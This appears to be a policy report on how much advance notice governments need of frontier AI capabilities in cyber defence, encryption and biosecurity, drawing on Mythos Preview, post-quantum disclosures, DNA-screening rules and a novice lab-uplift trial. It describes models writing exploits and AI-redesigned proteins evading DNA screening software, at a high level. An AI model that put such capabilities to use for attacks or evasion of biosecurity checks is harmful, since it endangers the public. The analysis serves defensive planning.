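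The published horizons also understate what models can do, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In separate tests on simulated company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was probably still improving at that point. In three of ten attempts, a newer version of Mythos Preview broke through a network that no model had beaten before. This shows that a model can improve noticeably without a new release for outsiders to count. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank's network, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

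The public learned all this because a government body had access to Mythos Preview and chose to publish. A planner who works only from public evidence therefore still relies on someone's privileged access, and gets the results later. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, called the institute's earlier trends report the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on the speed of progress. Even with access, officials did not forecast well. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", in comments reposted on longform.social.

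### What forecasters missed

Governments could also consult people with a good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's 2025 finding that AI experts and "superforecasters" (people chosen for their past accuracy) both underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

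A different set of forecasts, for 2025, was more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where it was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some respondents expected the test to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. That supports the sceptic's advice to trust the trend over intuition, although the AISI projections did extend the trend and were also too low.

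### A change of mind after inside data

In August 2026, shortly before METR reported on what it had seen inside Anthropic, a group of forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their forecasts had barely changed. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected". All of the forecasters now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

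These people follow public evidence about AI professionally, and a summary of private evidence moved their estimates by more than a year. The blog thezvi explains how they could have missed the acceleration. It says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from a jump at Mythos, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made a similar point in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the laboratories.

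In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also argues that the surprise was avoidable, telling forecasters that they "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". Six weeks before the surprise, Anthropic's document for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On this view, the public evidence was good enough but people didn't believe it, and the same disbelief would affect a secret briefing.

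The forecasters may also have revised their estimates too much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data two weeks after METR's report and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. A government that had examined only Anthropic's internal evidence could have misjudged the industry as a whole.

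OpenAI's figures also suggest that public tests make models look more useful than they are in ordinary work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. METR's November update estimated that leading models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, at least ten times as long. The two sets of tasks differ, so the ratio is rough. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than the tests and that the gap between the two is growing.

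This correction is probably smaller for hacking than for most work. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, and an attacker usually learns quickly whether an attempt to break into a system has worked. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI, and that METR staff found none of the AI designs useful.

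### General and specific preparation

Even an inaccurate trend may be enough for some defences. AISI concluded from its own alarming results that organisations should invest in "strong security baselines" now. A hospital that keeps copies of its records offline can recover from an attack whether a person or a model planned it. Other defensive work can't start until someone knows what the model can do.

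| A government can start without secret knowledge | It still needs to know |
|---|---|
| Make software owners able to install fixes within days | Which program has the flaw |
| Keep offline backups and practise restoring them | Which month to put emergency staff on call |
| Build systems whose encryption is easy to replace | Which algorithm has become weak |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Which dangerous orders a model could help someone disguise |

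A trend can help predict the month, but an error of just over four months either way leaves a window of almost nine months, which is a long time to keep emergency staff on call. A test of the model might also identify the flaw or the algorithm, which a trend cannot do.

General measures also make specific knowledge more useful. Three months' warning of a flaw does little for a water company that needs a year to install any fix, so a government that has neglected general measures will get less from access to the laboratories.

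### What advance knowledge is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the choice that someone would otherwise make. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the frontier is dangerous, meaning that some laboratory has a model that will soon make serious attacks easy. Otherwise the frontier is ordinary. The government can spend $2 billion on basic defence or $6 billion on strong defence. These invented totals, in billions of dollars, add the damage from attacks to the spending:

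| | Ordinary frontier | Dangerous frontier | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic defence | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 18 = 20 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 |
| Strong defence | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.6 |

Without more information, the government should choose basic defence, at an expected cost of $6.4 billion. If it could learn the true state in time, it would choose basic defence when the frontier was ordinary and strong defence when it was dangerous:

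expected cost with advance knowledge: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4

most that the knowledge is worth: 6.4 − 4.4 = $2 billion

A real test would be worth less because some of its results would be wrong. If it had the error rates from the earlier false-alarm example, catching 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of harmless ones, it would be worth about $1.5 billion.

Good public evidence reduces the value of secret knowledge. If the government concluded from public trends that a dangerous frontier was 80 per cent likely, it would choose strong defence without any secret knowledge. Perfect advance knowledge would then be worth only $0.8 billion, because it would help only by saving money if the frontier turned out to be ordinary. In this example, the knowledge is worth most when the chance of a dangerous frontier is about 29 per cent, because the two choices then have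 the same expected cost.

A briefing is worth nothing when the same choice is best whether the frontier is ordinary or dangerous. Suppose ordinary criminals already do so much harm that basic defence leads to $6 billion of damage even with an ordinary frontier, instead of $1 billion. Basic defence then costs $8 billion in total, while strong defence costs $7 billion. Strong defence is also cheaper if the frontier is dangerous, so the government should choose it without waiting for a briefing. This is the sceptic's argument, and it probably applies to measures such as backups that ordinary attacks already justify.

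But the calculation assumes that advance knowledge reveals only how dangerous the frontier is. Suppose testers with early access also list the flaws the model can exploit, and that repairing them costs $1 billion and cuts the damage under strong defence from $4 billion to $1 billion. The total cost of a dangerous frontier then falls from $10 billion to $8 billion. If the chance of a dangerous frontier is 20 per cent, the list has an expected value of $0.4 billion, even though learning only that the frontier was dangerous would have changed nothing.

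## How much warning does cyber defence need?

A list of flaws is useful only if someone can repair them before an attacker exploits them, and repair times vary widely. A web browser can update itself overnight, a hospital may need months to install a fix, and governments have given themselves until the 2030s to replace the encryption that protects much of the internet. Two episodes from 2026 provide real lead times and response times to compare. One began in April, when Claude Mythos Preview was announced, and the other at the end of November, with news that AI companies had found weaknesses in some forms of encryption.

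### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using it. By Anthropic's account, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) with little human help.

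Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of selling the model. The programme gave access to organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

CISA got a briefing but, at least at first, no access to the model. Even a briefing on the first day of internal use would have given it only six weeks' notice before the announcement. The UK AI Security Institute did get access and published its first results in April.

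The institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and the model completed every step in three of ten runs. In May the institute reported that a later version had done so in six of ten. The difference could be luck, because with so few runs, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about 37 per cent of the time. But the later version also succeeded against another network, where every earlier model had failed, so it probably was better.

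An attacker who succeeds in only 30 per cent of attempts is still dangerous if he can try again. Five independent attempts give him an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, security staff might notice the first failure and shut him out.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found, so the company described few of them. Two weeks later, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser that repaired 271 flaws found by an early version of the model. Firefox is a favourable case, because one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves.

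### How long a repair takes

For most software, a repair has three stages:

1. Whoever finds the flaw confirms that it is real and tells the software's maker.
2. The maker writes and tests a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days for this before it publishes the details.
3. Users install the fix. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Its 2025 report looked at devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws in these devices during the year, and the median repair took 32 days.

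Verizon's figures predate Mythos Preview, and some organisations have probably become faster since. Taking 55 days as the time for half of users to install a fix, the total from report to repair is:

fix written in two weeks: 14 + 55 = 69 days

fix written in 90 days: 90 + 55 = 145 days

Suppose defenders get 30 days' notice of a model's release, roughly what Executive Order 14409 offers the government, and hostile use begins 30 days after release. Defenders then have 60 days, which is too short for either repair to reach half of users. But a partial repair is still useful. With the notice, the quicker maker publishes its fix 46 days before the attacks begin instead of 16. Attackers can no longer use that flaw to enter any computer whose owner installs the fix in the extra month.

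Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until the fix comes out. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was, and a capable model makes this quicker. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England by spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. Those trusts had two months' public notice of the exact flaw and a free fix for most of their computers. A month's private notice of a model's abilities would have helped them little unless they had used that month to get faster at installing fixes.

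How much time Glasswing gave defenders depends on who else could build such a model. Rosen and Covino noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly already had similar cyber capabilities, and they put China's AI companies seven to eight months behind the American frontier. On 22 June, the NSA (2026) published a statement in which the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called for swift action because "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took this to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them.

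Defenders therefore had perhaps a few weeks before a similar model was on general sale, though with safeguards, and about eight months before a Chinese company might match Mythos Preview. The 145-day repair would fit within eight months but not within a few weeks. The Five Eyes statement cited no secret sources for its forecast, which suggests officials could have given this general warning from public evidence.

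Other weaknesses have lasted for years because nobody paid to remove them. *Cyber chief* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. A water company that runs its pumps on unsupported computers can't replace them in 30 days, and the threat from ordinary attackers is already a reason to start.

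### The encryption disclosures

Encryption takes longer to repair when the fault is in the mathematics rather than in a particular program. Every correct implementation of a weak design has the same weakness, so its users have to change the design or switch to another.

Warning worked well for HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Researchers had already shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one. HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to stay as secure, which removed much of its appeal. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew it about 17 hours after the company published the attack in July. The designers had weeks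 to check the work, and because HAWK was only a candidate, nobody had to replace it in a working system.

The theoretical attack Anthropic published on 30 November concerns standards that people do use. RSA and most other public-key methods would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, so the US government has approved replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack, which the unreleased Claude models found, targets these problems, and Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in both standards.

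The result is a long way from a practical attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, found that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves (Free Press Journal, *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*).

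The weekend before, rumours had spread that an American laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a version of RSA that banks rely on. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported two of the clues people relied on. An Anthropic engineer had drawn attention to the new review group, and an organiser of a workshop at MIT had renamed a session on "the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. People who relied on these clues were apparently wrong about RSA, but right that someone was withholding a discovery.

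In a notice on 2 December, after private disclosures by AI companies, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The two are compatible, since a threat could be serious for a few secret networks without being widespread. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, went further the next day and said there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

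An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a discovery other than the result Anthropic had just published (*NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, carried by Hindustan Times). Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

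Officials have not said who made the discovery either, or whether an unreleased model made it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that private breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning. Geller found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). This is somewhat reassuring, but outside experts can't assess a result they haven't seen.

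Faisal also relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. If the report is right, officials had at least a few weeks between learning of the problem and warning the public. They might have found the weakness anyway, because the NSA had reportedly been using AI to check encryption standards for months.

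### Why a month matters little for encryption

Governments had already set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. A US executive order of 22 June told agencies to move their high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Two days later, Vought (2026) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Britain's deadlines are 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for everyone else, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Whitehouse said the British timetable was still sufficient after the new discovery.

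Switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes years because an organisation first has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, and some of that is built into equipment for its whole working life. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix at once. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, which at least stops the problem from growing.

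Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and members of the public mostly get it through automatic updates. Progress is slower for equipment and software that organisations have to change themselves.

Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them later, once they can break the encryption. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting problem as an inequality. Data is at risk if:

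years it must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

Suppose a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years. It will finish replacing its encryption at the end of 2030, four years from now, and a rival will learn to break the old encryption at the end of 2034, eight years from now. Ten years of secrecy plus four years of replacement is longer than the eight years until the break, so some files could be read while they must still be secret. These are the files sent from 2025 through 2030 that the rival copied. Two of those six years have already passed, which leaves 48 months of files that earlier replacement could protect. If 30 days' notice lets the ministry finish 30 days earlier, it protects one of those months, or about 2 per cent.

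The owner of stolen data cannot get the copies back, but can sometimes make them useless. A ministry can change a stolen password, for example, but not an informant's name or a patient's medical history.

News of a discovery can still be valuable if it persuades people to bring a deadline forward by years. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, received a briefing on the undisclosed finding. According to Cornelißen, the company has since brought its target for post-quantum encryption forward to 2027. It may have had other reasons, since Anthropic's published result and the NSA's notice came out in the same week.

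Organisations also have to decide what to move to. Two days after Anthropic said it had less confidence in the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, the NSA said it wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum standards immediately. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, argued that stopping the move would be worse, because quantum computers would need far fewer resources to break RSA. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended hybrid schemes, which combine several methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. The NSA also wants systems that can easily swap one method for another, which would shorten the response time for the next discovery.

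A 30-day preview helps most with software that its maker can update directly:

| Defence | Response time | What 30 days' notice adds |
|---|---|---|
| Repair software that updates itself | Days to weeks once a fix exists | Often enough time to finish |
| Repair software that each organisation updates | About two to five months to reach half of users | A head start on writing the fix |
| Replace equipment that nobody can update | Years | Time to isolate and monitor it |
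| Replace encryption | Four to nine years on current timetables | About one month less of exposed traffic |
| Protect data that spies have already copied | No remedy | Time to change passwords, but nothing for lasting secrets |

### Should software makers hear first?

Governments write little of the world's software and run only part of its infrastructure, so one could object that laboratories should tell software makers and infrastructure firms what their models can do, and that telling officials matters much less. Glasswing supports this view, since Mozilla repaired Firefox without needing CISA to have the model. Scripps News reported that the British prime minister's spokeswoman made a similar point about encryption, saying that banks and the makers of phones and browsers "are the ones who will make these changes".

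Telling only the government can even delay a repair. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the flaw behind WannaCry for spying for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. The agency's conflict between spying and defence can arise with AI too. In June 2026 the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it was using to look for software weaknesses, according to the New York Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*. That article is a repost from the Russian state outlet RT of a New York Times report.

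The objection is right about ordinary software flaws. The laboratory should tell the maker as soon as it has confirmed the flaw, without waiting for a government preview. But a laboratory chooses its partners from organisations it has heard of, and a small hospital or regional water company is unlikely to be among them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI will strengthen defence only if governments at all levels, companies and nonprofits act to spread it widely. Rosen and Covino likewise think limiting a model to defenders gives them an advantage only if agencies share what they learn quickly enough for others to install fixes.

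Officials can do more about encryption. They can require their own agencies to replace it, and they know better than any company which foreign services are collecting whose messages. The NSA also passed the undisclosed discovery to the NCSC through classified channels, and eight technology companies, several of them rivals, publicly backed its advice. But Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the briefed companies asked the government for more detail.

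Companies that weren't briefed know even less. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA has advised operators of sensitive networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The guidance doesn't identify the method that the new discovery affects, so a company with a thousand systems to change can't tell which to change first. Naming the method would help the company choose, but would also show attackers where to look, and they could exploit a weakness in encryption for years before everyone had replaced the affected method. The case for telling the government first is therefore stronger for a weakness in encryption than for a flaw in a browser, provided that officials tell companies enough to set their priorities.

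## How much warning does biosecurity need?

Most biological defences take longer than a software repair, because people have to manufacture them, test them on volunteers and deliver them. Many also depend on knowing the pathogen. A software maker can start work as soon as a model finds a flaw, but a vaccine maker who learns from a test that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus still does not know which virus to prepare for.

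### From outbreak to protection

COVID-19 gives the fullest recent record of how long each defence takes. Doctors in Wuhan recognised a cluster of unusual pneumonia in the last days of December 2019, some three weeks after the earliest known patients fell ill. Such a delay matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is a sixteenth of the size, because it has doubled four fewer times. A network that checks sewage and hospital samples for unfamiliar pathogens could shorten the delay, but it takes years to build.

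Scientists designed a diagnostic test for COVID-19 quickly, but making and distributing tests took longer. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later the World Health Organization posted a German group's test. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent faulty kits to state laboratories in early February, and tests were not widely available to Americans until March.

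The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. Faster design would not save much time, because Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after seeing the sequence. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the rest.

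Authorisation also protects nobody until people get the injection. Britain, which moved faster than most countries, had given half its adults a first dose by 20 March 2021:

COVID-19: 326 days to authorisation + 108 days to reach half of adults = 434 days

CEPI's goal with the same rollout: 100 + 108 = 208 days

Even CEPI's 100-day goal depends on scientists having already prepared prototype vaccines for related viruses. Vaccine makers had a similar head start in 2020, because they knew which protein to target from years of work on two earlier coronaviruses. They might not have one against a pathogen designed to be unfamiliar.

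Some Covid drugs arrived before the vaccines and others after. By June 2020 a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some severely ill patients. Paxlovid, a pill that acts on the virus itself, reached American patients only in December 2021, although Pfizer had started from a compound it designed after the SARS outbreak of 2003.

A stockpile bought in advance is the quickest defence. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five, and officials put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They could do this because suitable antibiotics existed and the government had a reserve designed to deliver first supplies anywhere in the country within 12 hours. Filling a reserve takes years, and officials can let it run down. The United States handed out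 most of its stockpiled N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them by 2020.

### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic code usually has to buy synthetic DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that suppliers can check who the customer is and compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Unlike most biological defences, this screening works before an attack and does not require anyone to know which pathogen is coming.

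US rules on nucleic acid screening have been slow to form. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first published voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023 and then made screening a condition of federal research money. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 set that requirement aside and called for a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

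The replacement policy is stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with government-verified software. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that such software has not cleared. Institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

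But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, 29 months after the order that called for it. It also does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to them.

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, from October 2024, covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but it is not binding. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that his department had invited a think tank to present its cost-benefit analysis of screening, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). By August ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Britain cannot close the gap in screening alone, since ChinaTalk puts about 34 per cent of the world's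 DNA suppliers in China.

Suppliers can improve the screening software much faster than governments can write the rules. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that some proteins redesigned with AI could evade the software in computer tests, though it did not show that these proteins would be dangerous. The researchers had told the screening companies beforehand, and the companies shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times. This is the closest biological equivalent to patching a browser. Officials who tested an unreleased model could look for new redesigns that evade the software and report them to the same companies.

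### Five months of lead time

The preview of up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409 is only part of the lead time. After release, the developer can still refuse dangerous questions and ban suspicious users. Those safeguards disappear once someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, because users can strip them out. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months, which gives:

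30 days of preview + about 120 days until a comparable open-weight model = about 150 days

This sum could be too high or too low, because the table leaves out two possibilities. An attacker might get around the developer's safeguards on the day of release, in which case the 120 days would fall to zero. But the attacker would still have to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and make it work. That could take months, and the attacker might fail.

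| Measure | Response time | Against 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver drugs from a stockpile | Hours to days | Fits, if someone has already bought them |
| Update DNA-screening software | Probably weeks to months | Probably fits |
| Design and distribute a diagnostic test | Days to design, about two months to distribute | Short enough, but cannot start without the pathogen's sequence |
| Develop a vaccine | 326 days for COVID-19; CEPI's goal is 100 | CEPI's goal is short enough, but work cannot start without the sequence |
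| Develop a new drug | Nearly two years for Paxlovid | Too slow |
| Bring a screening rule into force | 29 months for the current American one | Too slow |
| Build a stockpile, a detection network or a set of prototype vaccines | Years | Too slow |

In the vaccine row, CEPI's 100 days begin when scientists have the pathogen's sequence. They are seven weeks shorter than the 150-day lead time, but if scientists get the sequence only after an attack, the lead time will have run out before work on the vaccine starts. A government could use the 150 days to reserve factory space or settle the design of a trial, which might save a few weeks later.

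Even if open-weight models trailed the frontier by eight months, the slow measures at the bottom of the table would take too long, so governments have to start them on the basis of a forecast. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a RAND report on biosecurity and AI, warns that waiting until more advanced biological threats are undeniable "will be waiting too long".

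Natural pandemics already justify most biosecurity work, so governments do not need a secret briefing on unreleased AI capabilities to justify it. In the foreword to its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report, the UK government says that biological risks regularly top its National Risk Register.

### Can AI models help someone make a weapon?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which it applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons. It had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its level for models that could give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that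 the model could do this. Anthropic later took the precaution of offering its Mythos models only to vetted organisations.

The best evidence on whether novices benefit from LLMs comes from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in summer 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory technique, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

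The main question was how many would complete three tasks that together resemble the path to making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | Participants | Completed all three tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI | 77 | 4 | 5.2% |
| Internet only | 76 | 5 | 6.6% |

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

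Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. In an analysis added later, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of the work depends on seeing what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which people may learn better from video than from text.

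The trial is consistent with the companies' decisions. The companies said they could not rule out serious help to novices, and neither could Hong and colleagues, who warned against using their result as a worst case. The trial is also out of date, because participants used models from mid-2025. A later model that gets DNA sequences right would remove one of the obstacles they met. On the other hand, a real attacker would have a harder time than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

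The trial also leaves out skilled people, who can recognise a model's mistakes. In work published in *Science* in August 2026, researchers used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the ingredient cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still had to keep the laboratory running, but if such laboratories spread, a lack of bench skills would be less of a barrier.

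Companies increasingly compare a new model with models anyone can already download. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the Beam model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". This comparison is sensible for a single release, but the baseline rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and each later release then looks harmless by comparison. Officials would therefore gain most from early notice of the first model to give a new kind of help with biological weapons, and of the first open-weight model to match it.

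### What DualChem adds

In October 2026 Scale AI published results from DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. Roughly 30 frontier models generally scored about 50 per cent, and the best scored about 67 per cent.

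The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as risk rose and benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Some of those answers were probably appropriate, because a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to chemists. But officials can't rely on a model to refuse a question just because it has identified the danger.

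DualChem's questions are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. The multiple-choice chemistry test in *Beam Model Technical Report* is public. However, DualChem still measures written answers, and the laboratory trial showed that these can be a poor guide to success in the lab. DualChem also covers chemistry, the subject the government chose, and provides little evidence about viruses.

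### Would a health agency hear in time?

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold. A specialised model that was strong at virology but weak at hacking would not qualify. General models tend to improve at both, so the government may well see the most capable ones anyway, but the order doesn't direct anyone to test their biological capabilities.

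The order also names no health agency, though it allows for coordination with "other agencies, as appropriate". It mentions rural hospitals only as owners of computers that need protection. Any access comes with nondisclosure requirements, which could prevent the NSA from telling health officials what it had seen.

The closest thing to a biosecurity channel is a group that the White House's science office promised in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the group will bring agencies together to monitor advances in AI and biology, but mentions no access to unreleased models. CAISI's testing agreements could provide that access. Its staff have included biosecurity specialists such as Steph Guerra, who says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity to test AI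 models for national security vulnerabilities. In 2024 the centre set up a testing taskforce that included the National Institutes of Health, but that agency mainly funds and carries out research. Other parts of the health department manage the stockpile and respond to outbreaks.

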